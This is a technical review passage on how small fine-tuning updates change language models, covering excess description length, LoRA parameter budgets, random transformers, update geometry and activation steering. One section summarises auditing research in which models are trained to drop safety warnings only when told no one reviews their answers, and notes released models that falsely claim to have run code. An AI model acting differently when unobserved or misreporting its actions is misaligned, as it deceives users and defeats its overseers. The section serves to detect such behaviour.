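Counting facts also doesn't cover skills that have a short description. Picking "reverse the word" from a list of simple operations takes only a few bits, yet the operation applies to every word.

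### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues propose excess description length (EDL) as a measure of how much generally useful information a model takes from its training data. EDL is the number of bits needed to encode the training answers while the model is learning from them, minus the bits needed to encode an equal number of new answers with the final model.

They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first one in a code based on the model's predictions, so a likely answer takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. Both then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, and Alice sends the next one. By the end, Bob has all the answers and the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

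Some of the bits Alice sent describe things that no amount of training would make predictable, such as which of two equally good words a writer happened to choose. New examples will contain just as many of these surprises. Donoway and colleagues subtract them by using the final model's loss on new examples:

EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n · L_test

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th question and answer, pᵢ₋₁ is the model's prediction after training on the earlier examples, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new ones, in bits. Anyone who logged the loss during the first pass through the data can calculate the formula's value.

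Suppose each answer is one of four labels, picked at random. Each label takes 2 bits to encode, so 100 labels take 200 bits. The model may memorize them all, but a new random label will still take 2 bits, so the EDL is 200 − 100 × 2 = 0. If memorizing the labels makes the model overconfident about new ones, its test loss rises above 2 bits per label and the EDL becomes negative.

EDL is measured in bits, as is Vergara-Browne and colleagues' task complexity, but only EDL depends on the training method, so two learning rates can give different EDL values for the same data. EDL also leaves out the bits needed to send the questions.

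### Learning which rule applies and learning new facts

In one of the paper's toy models, which represents elicitation, the learner already has several rules and only has to find out which one the task calls for. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?", for instance, could reply with "4", with "2 × 2" or by calling it a simple addition problem. One example shows it which kind of reply to give.

Suppose there are eight equally likely rules, and each gives a different answer to the first training question. The first answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode. It rules out seven rules, so every later answer takes no bits. The final model has a test loss of zero, and the EDL is 3 bits however long training continues.

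(A yes-or-no answer can supply 3 bits too, if it is unexpected. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes", the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, and seeing it settles the matter. Averaged over both possible answers, though, it still supplies less than one bit.)

Donoway and colleagues model teaching with the coupon collector's problem, in which someone draws coupons at random until they have the whole set. In a simple version, eight unfamiliar symbols each stand for one of eight values, and knowing one symbol's value doesn't help with the others. Each training example shows a random symbol with its value. The value takes 3 bits if the symbol is new to the model and none if the model has already seen it.

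After four examples, the model has on average seen 3.3 of the eight symbols, which took 9.9 bits. A new example would still take 1.8 bits on average, because it will probably show a symbol the model hasn't seen. Subtracting four times that loss leaves an EDL of only 2.9 bits. The table continues the calculation:

| Training examples | Choosing a known rule: total EDL | Per example | Learning eight new values: total EDL | Per example |
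|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.9 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 7.5 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.19 | 15.5 | 0.97 |
| 32 | 3 | 0.09 | 22.3 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 3 | 0.05 | 24.0 | 0.37 |

Both learners eventually answer perfectly, but the second has absorbed eight times as much information. The EDL per example falls from the start when the model is choosing among known rules, but when the model is learning new values, the EDL per example rises until most of the symbols have been seen and then falls. Donoway and colleagues predict the same two patterns for elicitation and teaching in real models.

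Instruction following may not fit either pattern neatly. If a task requires both a new format and a new ability, the model learns the format quickly, so the EDL per example can fall and then rise. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the response that contains the answer. That works for arithmetic, but in an essay or a letter the format is hard to separate from the answer. Learning to answer at all is also a large part of the task for a base model.

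EDL can also be low when a model has learned something new. If what it learns saves 1 bit per answer but applies to only 1% of requests, the gain averages 0.01 bits per request. A low EDL doesn't prove that the model encountered the rule in pretraining either, because a simple, entirely new rule may take only a few bits to learn. To connect the curves to what a model knew beforehand, researchers need models whose earlier training they control.

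### Controlling what the model knows beforehand

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning across several model families and sizes. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance. In the paper's controlled experiments, the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

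Donoway and colleagues preview very similar experiments from a companion paper, probably the same work, with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories-1B. In one, they first taught a model multiplication written with operators, then trained it on the target task. The earlier training changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation and lowered the information threshold by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they randomly shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

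The multiplication experiment is the most useful of these for interpreting small updates. Without it, the argument could become circular, because researchers could call a task elicitation on the grounds that it took few bits and then report that elicitation takes few bits. In this experiment, they knew the model had learned the skill because they had taught it. But the preview mentions only arithmetic and reasoning tasks, and multiplication is much narrower than answering any request.

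"A few bits" measures something different from the 25 million bits that Olmo3-7B's best IFEval score required. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs had to contain everything needed to reproduce the result, whereas EDL counts only what helps with new examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues were also aiming for the highest score they could get, and a large part of that performance may take far fewer bits.

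### Why fewer bits may not mean fewer parameters

*Bits That Count* also uses EDL to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. Dividing the EDL by the number of trainable parameters gives the information absorbed per parameter. According to the preview, LoRA falls behind once this figure passes a threshold of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching.

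This would mean that a rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B falls behind after absorbing between 26,000 and 260,000 bits in elicitation, or more than 2.6 million in teaching. More varied data raises the EDL and so requires more parameters. This is consistent with Thinking Machines' finding that the lowest ranks fall behind first as training continues.

Elicitation's lower threshold complicates the argument from small parameter counts. Donoway and colleagues connect it to elicitation's smaller need for information, but it also means that each parameter absorbs less information before LoRA falls behind, so elicitation needs more parameters per bit.

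Suppose eliciting a skill takes 1,000 bits and teaching a comparable one takes 100,000. With thresholds of 0.05 and 2 bits per parameter respectively, elicitation would need 20,000 parameters and teaching 50,000. Teaching would therefore take 100 times as many bits but only 2.5 times as many parameters. If these thresholds hold generally, the number of trained parameters is a much poorer test of whether training elicited a skill or taught it than the number of bits.

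That complicates the proposal in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* to use parameter counts to tell elicitation from teaching. In that paper, training 10 to 100 random parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. The two works may still be compatible, since matching full fine-tuning takes many more parameters than closing half the gap. Donoway and colleagues say that the theoretical basis and exact values of the thresholds remain open questions. Their analysis also covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply directly to the RL runs in which TinyLoRA did best.

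### Bringing out hidden behaviours with part of a LoRA

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use a restricted parameter budget to test whether a model has a hidden behaviour, meaning one that appears only in circumstances an auditor might not think to try. They train a random fraction of the parameters on blatant examples of the behaviour and see whether the model adopts it more readily than a control does.

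They first made their own models with known histories. Five versions of Qwen3-8B each learned a bad habit that appeared only when the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) indicated that nobody would review the responses. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a control version trained with the same kind of system prompt but only on good responses. Ten standard attacks, meant to trick a model into revealing a hidden habit, failed to distinguish the five models from their controls.

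Kane and colleagues then trained each model on 450 examples of the bad habit, without the special system prompt. With 5% of the parameters trainable, every model that already had the habit showed it more strongly than its control. For most habits, the difference was largest when they trained 3% to 10% of the parameters. With too few trainable parameters, neither model learned anything, and with too many, the control caught up.

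The versions in each pair differ only in their earlier training, so this is good evidence that bringing out a behaviour takes a smaller budget when the model has already learned it. Seven models from AuditBench, a collection made by other researchers, gave similar results, most clearly with 10% to 20% of the LoRA parameters. The training examples for these models were only related to the hidden behaviour. For instance, the examples for a model that had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation dismissed internal safety checks and argued for releasing powerful models quickly. Kane and colleagues chose these seven models because they showed their behaviours clearly, so less pronounced behaviours might be harder to detect.

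### Results for Qwen and Gemma

The most striking comparisons use released models to which nobody had deliberately added a hidden behaviour. In the table, a score of 1 means that training 5% of a rank-32 LoRA's parameters worked as well as training all of them:

| Model | Behaviour in the training examples | Known in this model? | Score with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claiming to have run code when it had not | Yes | 0.64 |
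| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Lashing out at the user | No | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Recommending hard drugs | No | 0.00 |
| Gemma3-27b-it | Expressing distress | Yes | 0.89 |
| Gemma3-27b-it | Answering English questions in Greek | No | 0.00 |
| Gemma3-27b-it | Mentioning birds in almost every sentence | No | 0.00 |

Kane and colleagues could check the Qwen results against an independent source. An automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code. The search found no prompt that made the model lash out in about a million attempts, and none that made it recommend hard drugs in about 920,000. Before the new training, Qwen scored at most 1 out of 100 on all three behaviours, so a higher starting score can't explain the difference between them.

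Gemma's 0.89 makes training 5% of the LoRA look more effective than it was. A judge model scored Gemma's responses 15 out of 100 for distress before any training, 35 after training 5% of the LoRA and 39 after training all of it. The 0.89 is 35 divided by 39, which includes the 15 points Gemma started with. Subtracting those points from both scores gives a performance gap recovered of 20 out of 24, or about 83%.

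The 39 is also an odd target, because with the whole LoRA trainable, Gemma's distress rose to 61 after 20 training steps and then fell. Measured against that peak, training 5% recovered about 43% of the gap. But the two control behaviours stayed below 1 out of 100, so the contrast holds with either target.

The paper gives two different budgets for Gemma. It concludes that Gemma needs 15% to 25% of the LoRA parameters to match full training when comparing it with OLMo and an older Qwen model, neither of which usually expresses distress, but it describes 5% as sufficient when comparing distress with Greek and birds. The confidence interval for the 5% result runs from 0.60 to 1.27, so 5% could fall well short of full training. It is safer to conclude that 5% brings out much of Gemma's distress and that a full match may take several times as many parameters.

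### A difference in tendencies

These experiments don't compare abilities the models have with abilities they lack. Gemma can presumably write Greek and mention birds when asked, but it doesn't tend to do so unprompted, and Kane and colleagues say they set out to study that tendency. The size of the budget therefore depends on more than whether the model already has the ability.

A base model can already write an answer, and sometimes does. Instruction tuning might therefore be more like strengthening Gemma's distress than making it answer in Greek. If so, we would expect it to require changing fewer parameters. This is only an analogy, and Kane and colleagues did not test base models.

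The budgets are also far larger than TinyLoRA's. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, 5% of a rank-32 LoRA on every matrix would be 4.2 million parameters, which is more than a whole rank-1 LoRA and over 300,000 times TinyLoRA's 13. The models in the table are several times larger than Llama-3.1-8B.

The control behaviours also did not fail for lack of capacity. At 2 bits each, 4.2 million numbers could hold 8.4 million bits. If a training response has about 300 tokens and each token supplies 1 bit, 500 examples contain only 150,000 bits.

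A more likely reason is that training stopped too soon. For Gemma and Qwen, Kane and colleagues trained every fraction of the LoRA for 100 steps at the same learning rate. At a fixed rate, training fewer parameters changes the model less with each step. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, searched for a good learning rate at each size. With more steps or a higher rate, training 5% of the LoRA might well have made Gemma answer in Greek.

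The test seems to measure how far a model has to move before a behaviour appears. This can separate hidden behaviours from absent ones, but a zero at 5% doesn't show that an update of that size can't teach the behaviour. Other differences between the datasets could matter too, since falsely claiming to have run code may add only a sentence to an otherwise normal answer, while lashing out changes the tone of the whole response. Qwen's makers may also have trained it not to insult users or recommend drugs, which would make those behaviours harder to bring out. That can't be the whole explanation, because Greek and birds gave the same result in Gemma. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often their method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

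### Small updates to networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so training a small part of it directly tests whether success requires earlier knowledge. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues trained only the parameters of BatchNorm, a type of normalization, in such networks. Giannou and colleagues later studied theoretically what tuning only the normalization layers can achieve.

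In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) ran the experiment on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They gave every layer random weights, froze the attention and feed-forward blocks, and trained only the output matrix and the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors.

The networks had two layers and learned four tasks. One was addition in which the count starts again from zero at 199. Another was ordinary addition of ten-digit numbers. In the third, the network had to find a marker earlier in a sequence and report the value next to it, and in the last, it had to judge whether a string of brackets was balanced. The table gives accuracy for networks of different widths:

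| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition that restarts at 199 | 100.0% | 1.3% | 100.0% |
| Finding a marked value | 100.0% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0% | 26.6% | 100.0% |
| Balanced brackets | 100.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The wide random networks solved all four tasks perfectly on examples they had not trained on. Zhong and Andreas explain that the trained embeddings steer the network's activations into a low-dimensional subspace where its random layers already compute what the task requires. A wider network has many more such subspaces, which fits the failures at width 16.

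The network learned the bracket task with only 8,192 trained numbers. The task has four tokens, two for brackets and two for the possible verdicts, so the token embeddings and the output matrix each have 4 × 1,024 numbers. Training only these, with the position vectors frozen as well as the two layers, still gave a score of 100%. The frozen layers contain about 25 million weights, and the trained numbers are about 0.03% as many. A rank-1 LoRA is about the same share of Llama-3.1-8B.

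This shows that success after training a small share of the parameters does not prove that a model acquired the relevant knowledge in pretraining. The frozen weights did most of the computing, but they had not been trained on brackets. A large network can contain useful operations by chance, such as comparing tokens or copying a value from an earlier position, and a small trained part can use them.

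Zhong and Andreas trained smaller networks, with a width of 128, to memorize random associations between pairs of numbers and a third number. With every weight trainable, a network memorized 80.5% of the associations, or 2.88 bits per parameter. With its layers left random, it memorized 4.5%, or 0.41 bits per trained parameter. Random layers can't supply an arbitrary fact, so the trained parameters have to store it, and here they stored fewer bits each than the parameters of a fully trained network.

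Language falls in between. On simple children's stories, networks with random layers and trained embeddings could produce grammatical sentences that were mostly nonsense. These networks also had to be much wider than fully trained ones to predict the text equally well.

When a very small update gives a language model a skill, there is still fairly strong reason to think the model already had the knowledge behind it. Even the bracket network trained 630 times as many numbers as TinyLoRA's 13, for a far simpler task. Solving a word problem requires many specific facts about English, which neither TinyLoRA's 208 bits nor a random network could provide. The argument is weaker for updates with thousands or millions of numbers, because training could then add a simple skill as well as bring out an existing one.

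The closest control for instruction following is Vergara-Browne and colleagues' comparison of pretrained and random weights on IFEval. It shows that pretraining matters, but not whether the model learned to answer requests during pretraining or only learned the language and facts that answering requires. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could pretrain two models on the same text, except with every question-and-answer pair removed for one of them, and compare how large an update each model needs. The multiplication experiment already follows this design for a single skill.

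## Do different small updates make the same change inside the model?

If the low-dimensional reading is right, updates from different random seeds, datasets and methods should overlap. So far, researchers have found little overlap between the weight changes in LoRA updates, even when the tuned models behave almost the same way. The updates change activations in much more similar ways, at least when they share training data. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and other narrow tasks rather than from base models learning to answer requests.

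### Three places to look for a shared change

A change can have few dimensions in the weights, in the activations or in the output probabilities.

We can write each run's weight delta as one long list of numbers. The change is low-dimensional if the lists from successful runs all lie near a line, a plane or some other small subspace. Low rank is a different property, which describes one matrix in one run.

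The change in activations is the difference between the base and tuned models' internal vectors at some layer when both models are given the same text. This change is low-dimensional if the differences lie along the same few directions for every text.

The same subtraction can be applied to the scores the two models give each possible next token. Hewitt and colleagues' 15 fixed score changes are one-dimensional in this sense, because they add the same list of adjustments at every step. Their rule against repetition has many dimensions, because it penalizes different tokens in each response.

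A result about one of these doesn't carry over to the others. Changing a single matrix can shift later activations in many directions, because later layers combine its effect with everything else in the text. Many different weight changes can also have the same effect. For example, if a layer's inputs never vary along some direction, training can change how the layer responds to that direction without affecting its output.

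Researchers usually measure agreement between two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be far larger than expected by chance, even though it looks small.

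### Rank one in 224 matrices

A rank-1 update adds baᵀ to a weight matrix, so the output for an input x changes by b(a·x). Suppose a is (1, −1) and b is (2, 1). For the input (3, 1), a·x is 2 and the output changes by (4, 2). For (1, 3), a·x is −2 and the output changes by (−4, −2). For (2, 2), a·x is zero and the output doesn't change.

Rank-1 LoRA on all seven matrices in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers trains 224 pairs of vectors, one per matrix, so it isn't a one-dimensional change to the model. Only two matrices per layer, the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix, write directly into the vector that passes between layers, so the update can directly change that vector along up to 64 directions. The other 160 pairs act indirectly, by changing the attention queries, keys and values and the inner activations of the feed-forward blocks.

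The 64 directions could also end up nearly parallel, which would make their direct effect close to one-dimensional. We can't tell from the rank set before training which of these happens.

### Different seeds, similar effects

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared several small updates to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model that was already instruction-tuned. They trained rank-32 LoRA on its attention matrices, using a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems.

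Nikolich and colleagues ran the same SFT with two seeds, and the cosine between the resulting weight changes was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. But each matrix's strongest output direction had a cosine of 0.99 between seeds, while the strongest input direction had a cosine of just 0.07. A model halfway between the two trained models had almost the same loss as either one, so they consider the two the same solution.

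For rank-1 updates, the cosine between two matrices equals the cosine of their output vectors times the cosine of their input vectors. Multiplying 0.99 by 0.07 gives 0.07, which matches the figure for the whole delta at the lowest learning rate. The real updates had 32 terms per matrix, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests the disagreement came almost entirely from the inputs.

LoRA's starting values explain why. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* shows that the gradient for A contains B as a factor. B starts at zero, so the first training step can't change A. Later steps change it, but it may stay close to its random starting values, which are different for every seed.

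Two updates can still have similar effects even if they respond to different input directions. Suppose fitting the training data requires more output along u when the input lies along v. Full fine-tuning would add a multiple of uvᵀ to the weights. A rank-1 LoRA with a random input vector a first learns a multiple of (v·a)u as its output vector, so for an input x, the layer's output changes along u in proportion to (v·a)(a·x).

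Let v be (1, 0), and let the two seeds start with a = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (0.8, −0.6). These input vectors are perpendicular, so the cosine between the two updates is zero:

| Input | Change along u, first seed | Change along u, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), as in the training data | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| (0, 1), absent from the training data | 0.48 | −0.48 |

For an input along v, the change is proportional to (v·a)², which can't be negative, so both updates move the output in the right direction. On the other input, they move it in opposite directions. Adding more terms, each with its own random input vector, tends to cancel these accidental responses.

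*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), a study of models that predict brain activity, found the same combination. LoRA updates from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.026, but the changes they made to the predictions had a correlation of 0.934 under one shared output layer. The updates weren't negligible, since their largest singular value was 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the frozen matrix. The paper attributes the low cosine similarity to the random starting values of A and recommends comparing such updates by their activations instead of their weights.

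A near-zero cosine between two LoRA updates is therefore weak evidence that they do different things. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) reports near-zero similarity between updates trained separately on GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of math problems. Two runs on GSM8K alone with different seeds might have been just as dissimilar. Adding a penalty during training pushed the GSM8K and SVAMP updates into a shared subspace.

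But different seeds don't always lead to the same behaviour. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) reports results for general instruction tuning of Qwen3-8B with three seeds. With ordinary LoRA, GSM8K scores stayed between 91.7 and 92.4, but TruthfulQA scores were 48.8, 55.1 and 55.8. With DomLoRA, a variant that places the updates differently, TruthfulQA scores stayed between 57.0 and 57.6. Runs may differ more when trained on general instruction data than on mathematics, and some methods seem to be more consistent than others.

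### Different training methods

Nikolich and colleagues also kept the seed fixed and changed the training method. One version of SFT used only the correct solutions. Offline GRPO weighted each solution by how its reward compared with those of other solutions to the same problem, and online GRPO did the same with solutions the model wrote during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of a better and a worse solution.

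| Method | Cosine with the SFT delta | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | none | 94.0% |
| SFT | 1 | 87.6% |
| Offline GRPO | about 0.7 to 0.8 | 87.3% |
| DPO | at most 0.13 | 94.2% |
| Online GRPO | 0.025 | 93.7% |

SFT on correct solutions alone produced a delta with a cosine similarity of 0.977 to the delta from ordinary SFT. Part of that agreement came from the two runs sharing a seed, and therefore the same random A matrix. The shared seed also weakens the finding that most of the methods read from nearly the same input directions, since these directions hardly agreed once the seed changed.

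The low cosines for DPO and online GRPO are weaker evidence against shared directions than they first appear, because the methods didn't reach the same result. SFT made the model worse at these problems, while DPO and online GRPO left its accuracy about where it had started. The online GRPO delta was also only about a tenth the size of the SFT delta. The low-dimensional reading predicts similar directions only for updates that produce the same behaviour, not for one that does damage and another that does very little.

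DPO did seem to change the activations differently as well. Its strongest output directions had a cosine of only 0.11 with those of SFT, which random input vectors can't easily explain. The DPO model's correct answers to a recent AIME competition also had a median length of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for the SFT model. With such different behaviour, one wouldn't expect the same internal change. DPO also used a learning rate ten times lower. In a separate test with SFT, a tenfold change in the learning rate was enough to reduce the cosine between two deltas to about 0.55.

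Agreement across methods would be more informative if the tuned models behaved alike. Researchers could tune one base model with LoRA, with added biases and with RL to similar IFEval scores. They could then find the main directions in which one version's activations differ from the base model's and remove those directions from the other two. If the other two stopped following instructions, the change in activations would be low-dimensional, even if the weight changes had little in common.

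Researchers have studied this sort of convergence for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Nikolich and colleagues cite two 2025 workshop papers on it, one by Soligo and colleagues on convergent linear representations of the behaviour and one by Arturi and colleagues on shared parameter subspaces. But a general tendency to misbehave may be a simpler target than instruction following. A single direction could plausibly make a model more malicious in every response, but a model that follows instructions has to do something different for each instruction.

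### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning avoids one of these problems, because the two methods can reach nearly equal scores. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, RoBERTa reached 87.5% on the MultiNLI sentence-pair test with full fine-tuning, 86.8% with rank-1 LoRA and 87.0% with rank-8 LoRA.

The study split each weight matrix into singular directions before and after tuning. For each of the ten strongest directions in a tuned matrix, it then found the closest match among all the original directions. After full fine-tuning, each strong direction nearly always had a close match. After LoRA at low ranks, some of the strongest directions had almost no similarity to any original direction. The study calls these intruder dimensions.

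The same contrast appeared between fully fine-tuned and LoRA-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B trained on Alpaca, so it also occurs when a base model learns to follow instructions. But those versions came from different developers, and the study didn't match their scores. The contrast faded at very high ranks. A rank-2,048 update that trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics had no intruder dimensions and looked much like full fine-tuning.

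A delta from full fine-tuning also spreads over far more directions than a LoRA delta. On MultiNLI, its effective rank (an estimate of how many directions hold most of the change) was above 400, while a rank-8 LoRA's can't exceed 8. Both methods reached nearly equal accuracy, so most of the directions in the full delta can't have been necessary for the task.

Nor did LoRA's new directions need to be as strong as training had made them. The study weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix of the RoBERTa models and measured the change in accuracy on MultiNLI, relative to the accuracy before weakening:

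| Strength kept | Rank-1 LoRA | Rank-8 LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.6% | −0.2% |
| 50% | −2.7% | −0.6% |
| 10% | −18.7% | −5.1% |

Halving these directions hardly affected accuracy, but it reversed 14% of the damage that rank-1 tuning had done to the model's predictions of ordinary text, and 20% of the damage from rank-8 tuning. The directions that stand out most in a weight comparison can therefore get much of their size from something other than the task. Cutting them to 10% of their size lowered accuracy more, so they do contribute to the task. The rank-8 model lost much less accuracy than the rank-1 model, perhaps because the rest of its update could make up for the loss.

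Full fine-tuning and LoRA reach similar accuracy through very different weight changes, which favours the re-expression reading as far as the weights are concerned. These results don't show whether both changes move the activations in the same way. The study also found similar numbers of intruder dimensions across five seeds, but the directions themselves may have differed.

### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

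RL without LoRA provides some evidence that separate training runs change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO, which they count as a form of RL, twice on an 8B model that had already been through SFT. Each run changed about 37% of the weights. If those weights were chosen at random, about 37% of the weights changed in one run would also have changed in the other. The actual overlap was about 60%.

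In another comparison, the two training runs used different seeds, data and algorithms. The weights that both runs changed made up 59% of those changed by the first run and 33% of those changed by the second, compared with 23% and 13% expected by chance.

When they repeated a run but froze every weight that had stayed the same the first time, they got almost exactly the same model. At least 90% of its weights matched the original run's to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. Training this set of weights was therefore enough to nearly reproduce the model, but the set isn't necessary for good results, since Adewuyi and colleagues got equally good results from random selections of weights with almost no overlap.

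Two runs could also change the same weights in opposite directions. Rounding may account for some of the overlap. The models store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so a smaller adjustment can disappear, while a weight near 0.001 has much finer steps. Small changes are therefore more likely to survive in small weights, and both runs start with the same small weights. The runs could overlap more than chance predicts even if their changes before rounding were unrelated.

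Rounding could also help explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL hardly changed the normalization layers, because a gain just below 1 has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes. A method that trains only gains changes parameters that ordinary RL leaves almost untouched, so if both methods can produce the same behaviour, they do so through different weights.

Sparsity seems to depend less on the algorithm than on whose text the model learns from. SFT on correct solutions from the model's own outputs left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest a model needs little adjustment when it already gives the training text a high probability. This explanation fits the re-expression reading, but it concerns how many weights change, not whether different runs make the same change.

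### A separate direction for each instruction

Activations make it possible to look for an instruction directly. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, gave a model pairs of requests that were identical except for one added requirement, such as answering in JSON. At a chosen layer, they took the model's vector for the last token of each request, subtracted the vector without the requirement from the vector with it, and averaged the differences:

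v = average of (x⁺ − x)

They scaled v to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer while the model wrote its answer. For format requirements, they chose the multiple that brought the activations to the level typical of requests containing the requirement.

They tested four instruction-tuned models on the format requirements in IFEval. When the request didn't mention the requirement, the models met it about 10% of the time without the vector and about 30% of the time with it. When the request did mention it, the vector noticeably helped two of the four models. The effect of a vector for brevity could be increased gradually. As its strength rose from 0 to 40, one model's film plot shrank from 324 words to 23.

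Stolfo and colleagues computed a separate vector for each format, each language, and each word that an answer had to include. The vector for German promoted common German words, and the one for JSON promoted brackets and the word "json". Following such instructions therefore involves many directions, although the vectors could still share a common part.

Averaging also loses whatever varies between requests. The method worked poorly when the response had to end with a particular sentence, because each request named a different sentence and the vector could only represent what the requests had in common. Fixed vectors from bias tuning have the same limitation.

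Vectors computed in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 made the base version meet more format requirements, at both 2B and 9B parameters. In the 2B model, they worked better than vectors computed in the base model itself. The brevity vector from the tuned 9B model also shortened the base model's answers.

This is fairly good evidence for re-expression. The base model's later layers already produced the right format when they received the right vector, so tuning didn't have to create that ability. Tuning may instead have improved the earlier step of turning the written requirement into that vector. But Stolfo and colleagues use "instruction" to mean a constraint on the output, so their vectors don't show whether the general habit of answering has its own direction.

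### Features that separate a base model from its chat version

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for everything that differs between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. They used a crosscoder, a method that breaks both models' activations into a shared dictionary of features. Each feature has one strength for a given text, but a separate direction in each model:

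base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base), chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

If a feature's direction has almost zero length in the base model, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. The original version of the method found 3,176 such features, but most were not exclusive to the chat model. Its training penalizes the length of every direction, which can shrink a direction to zero even when the base model uses the feature a little. The method can also assign each model a different feature for something both models share. Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once, which largely fixed both problems.

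They then tested how much of the difference in behaviour the features explained. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added some of the chat features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the predicted token probabilities were from the chat model's own, and how much of that gap the added features closed.

The gap was more than three times as large near the start of a response as over the whole response. Over nine early tokens, the 1,588 most chat-specific features closed 50% of the gap, and the next 1,588 closed 6%. The whole dictionary closed 78% of the early gap and 59% of the gap over full responses.

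Some features matter far more than others, but 1,588 is still a large number. The method allowed about 100 active features per token on average, and many of the chat features responded to particular situations, such as harmful requests, false claims by the user, questions about the model's own feelings or requests for an answer of a certain length. This suggests that a chat model's behaviour consists of many separate changes, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the low-dimensional reading. However, the number of features depends on how finely the dictionary divides the activations, and a chat model's training covers much more than light instruction tuning.

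The difference between the base and chat models was concentrated more in a few tokens than in a few features. About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at only these tokens and the base model's everywhere else, which closed as much of the gap as the 1,588 features did, or slightly more. A small update might therefore have a large effect by changing what the model computes at a few positions just before it answers, even if that change differs from one request to the next.

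In all these tests, the second half of the network came from the chat model, so they don't show that adding the features would turn the base model into a chat model. The method also can't distinguish a feature that tuning created from one that the base model already had and the chat model uses in new situations.
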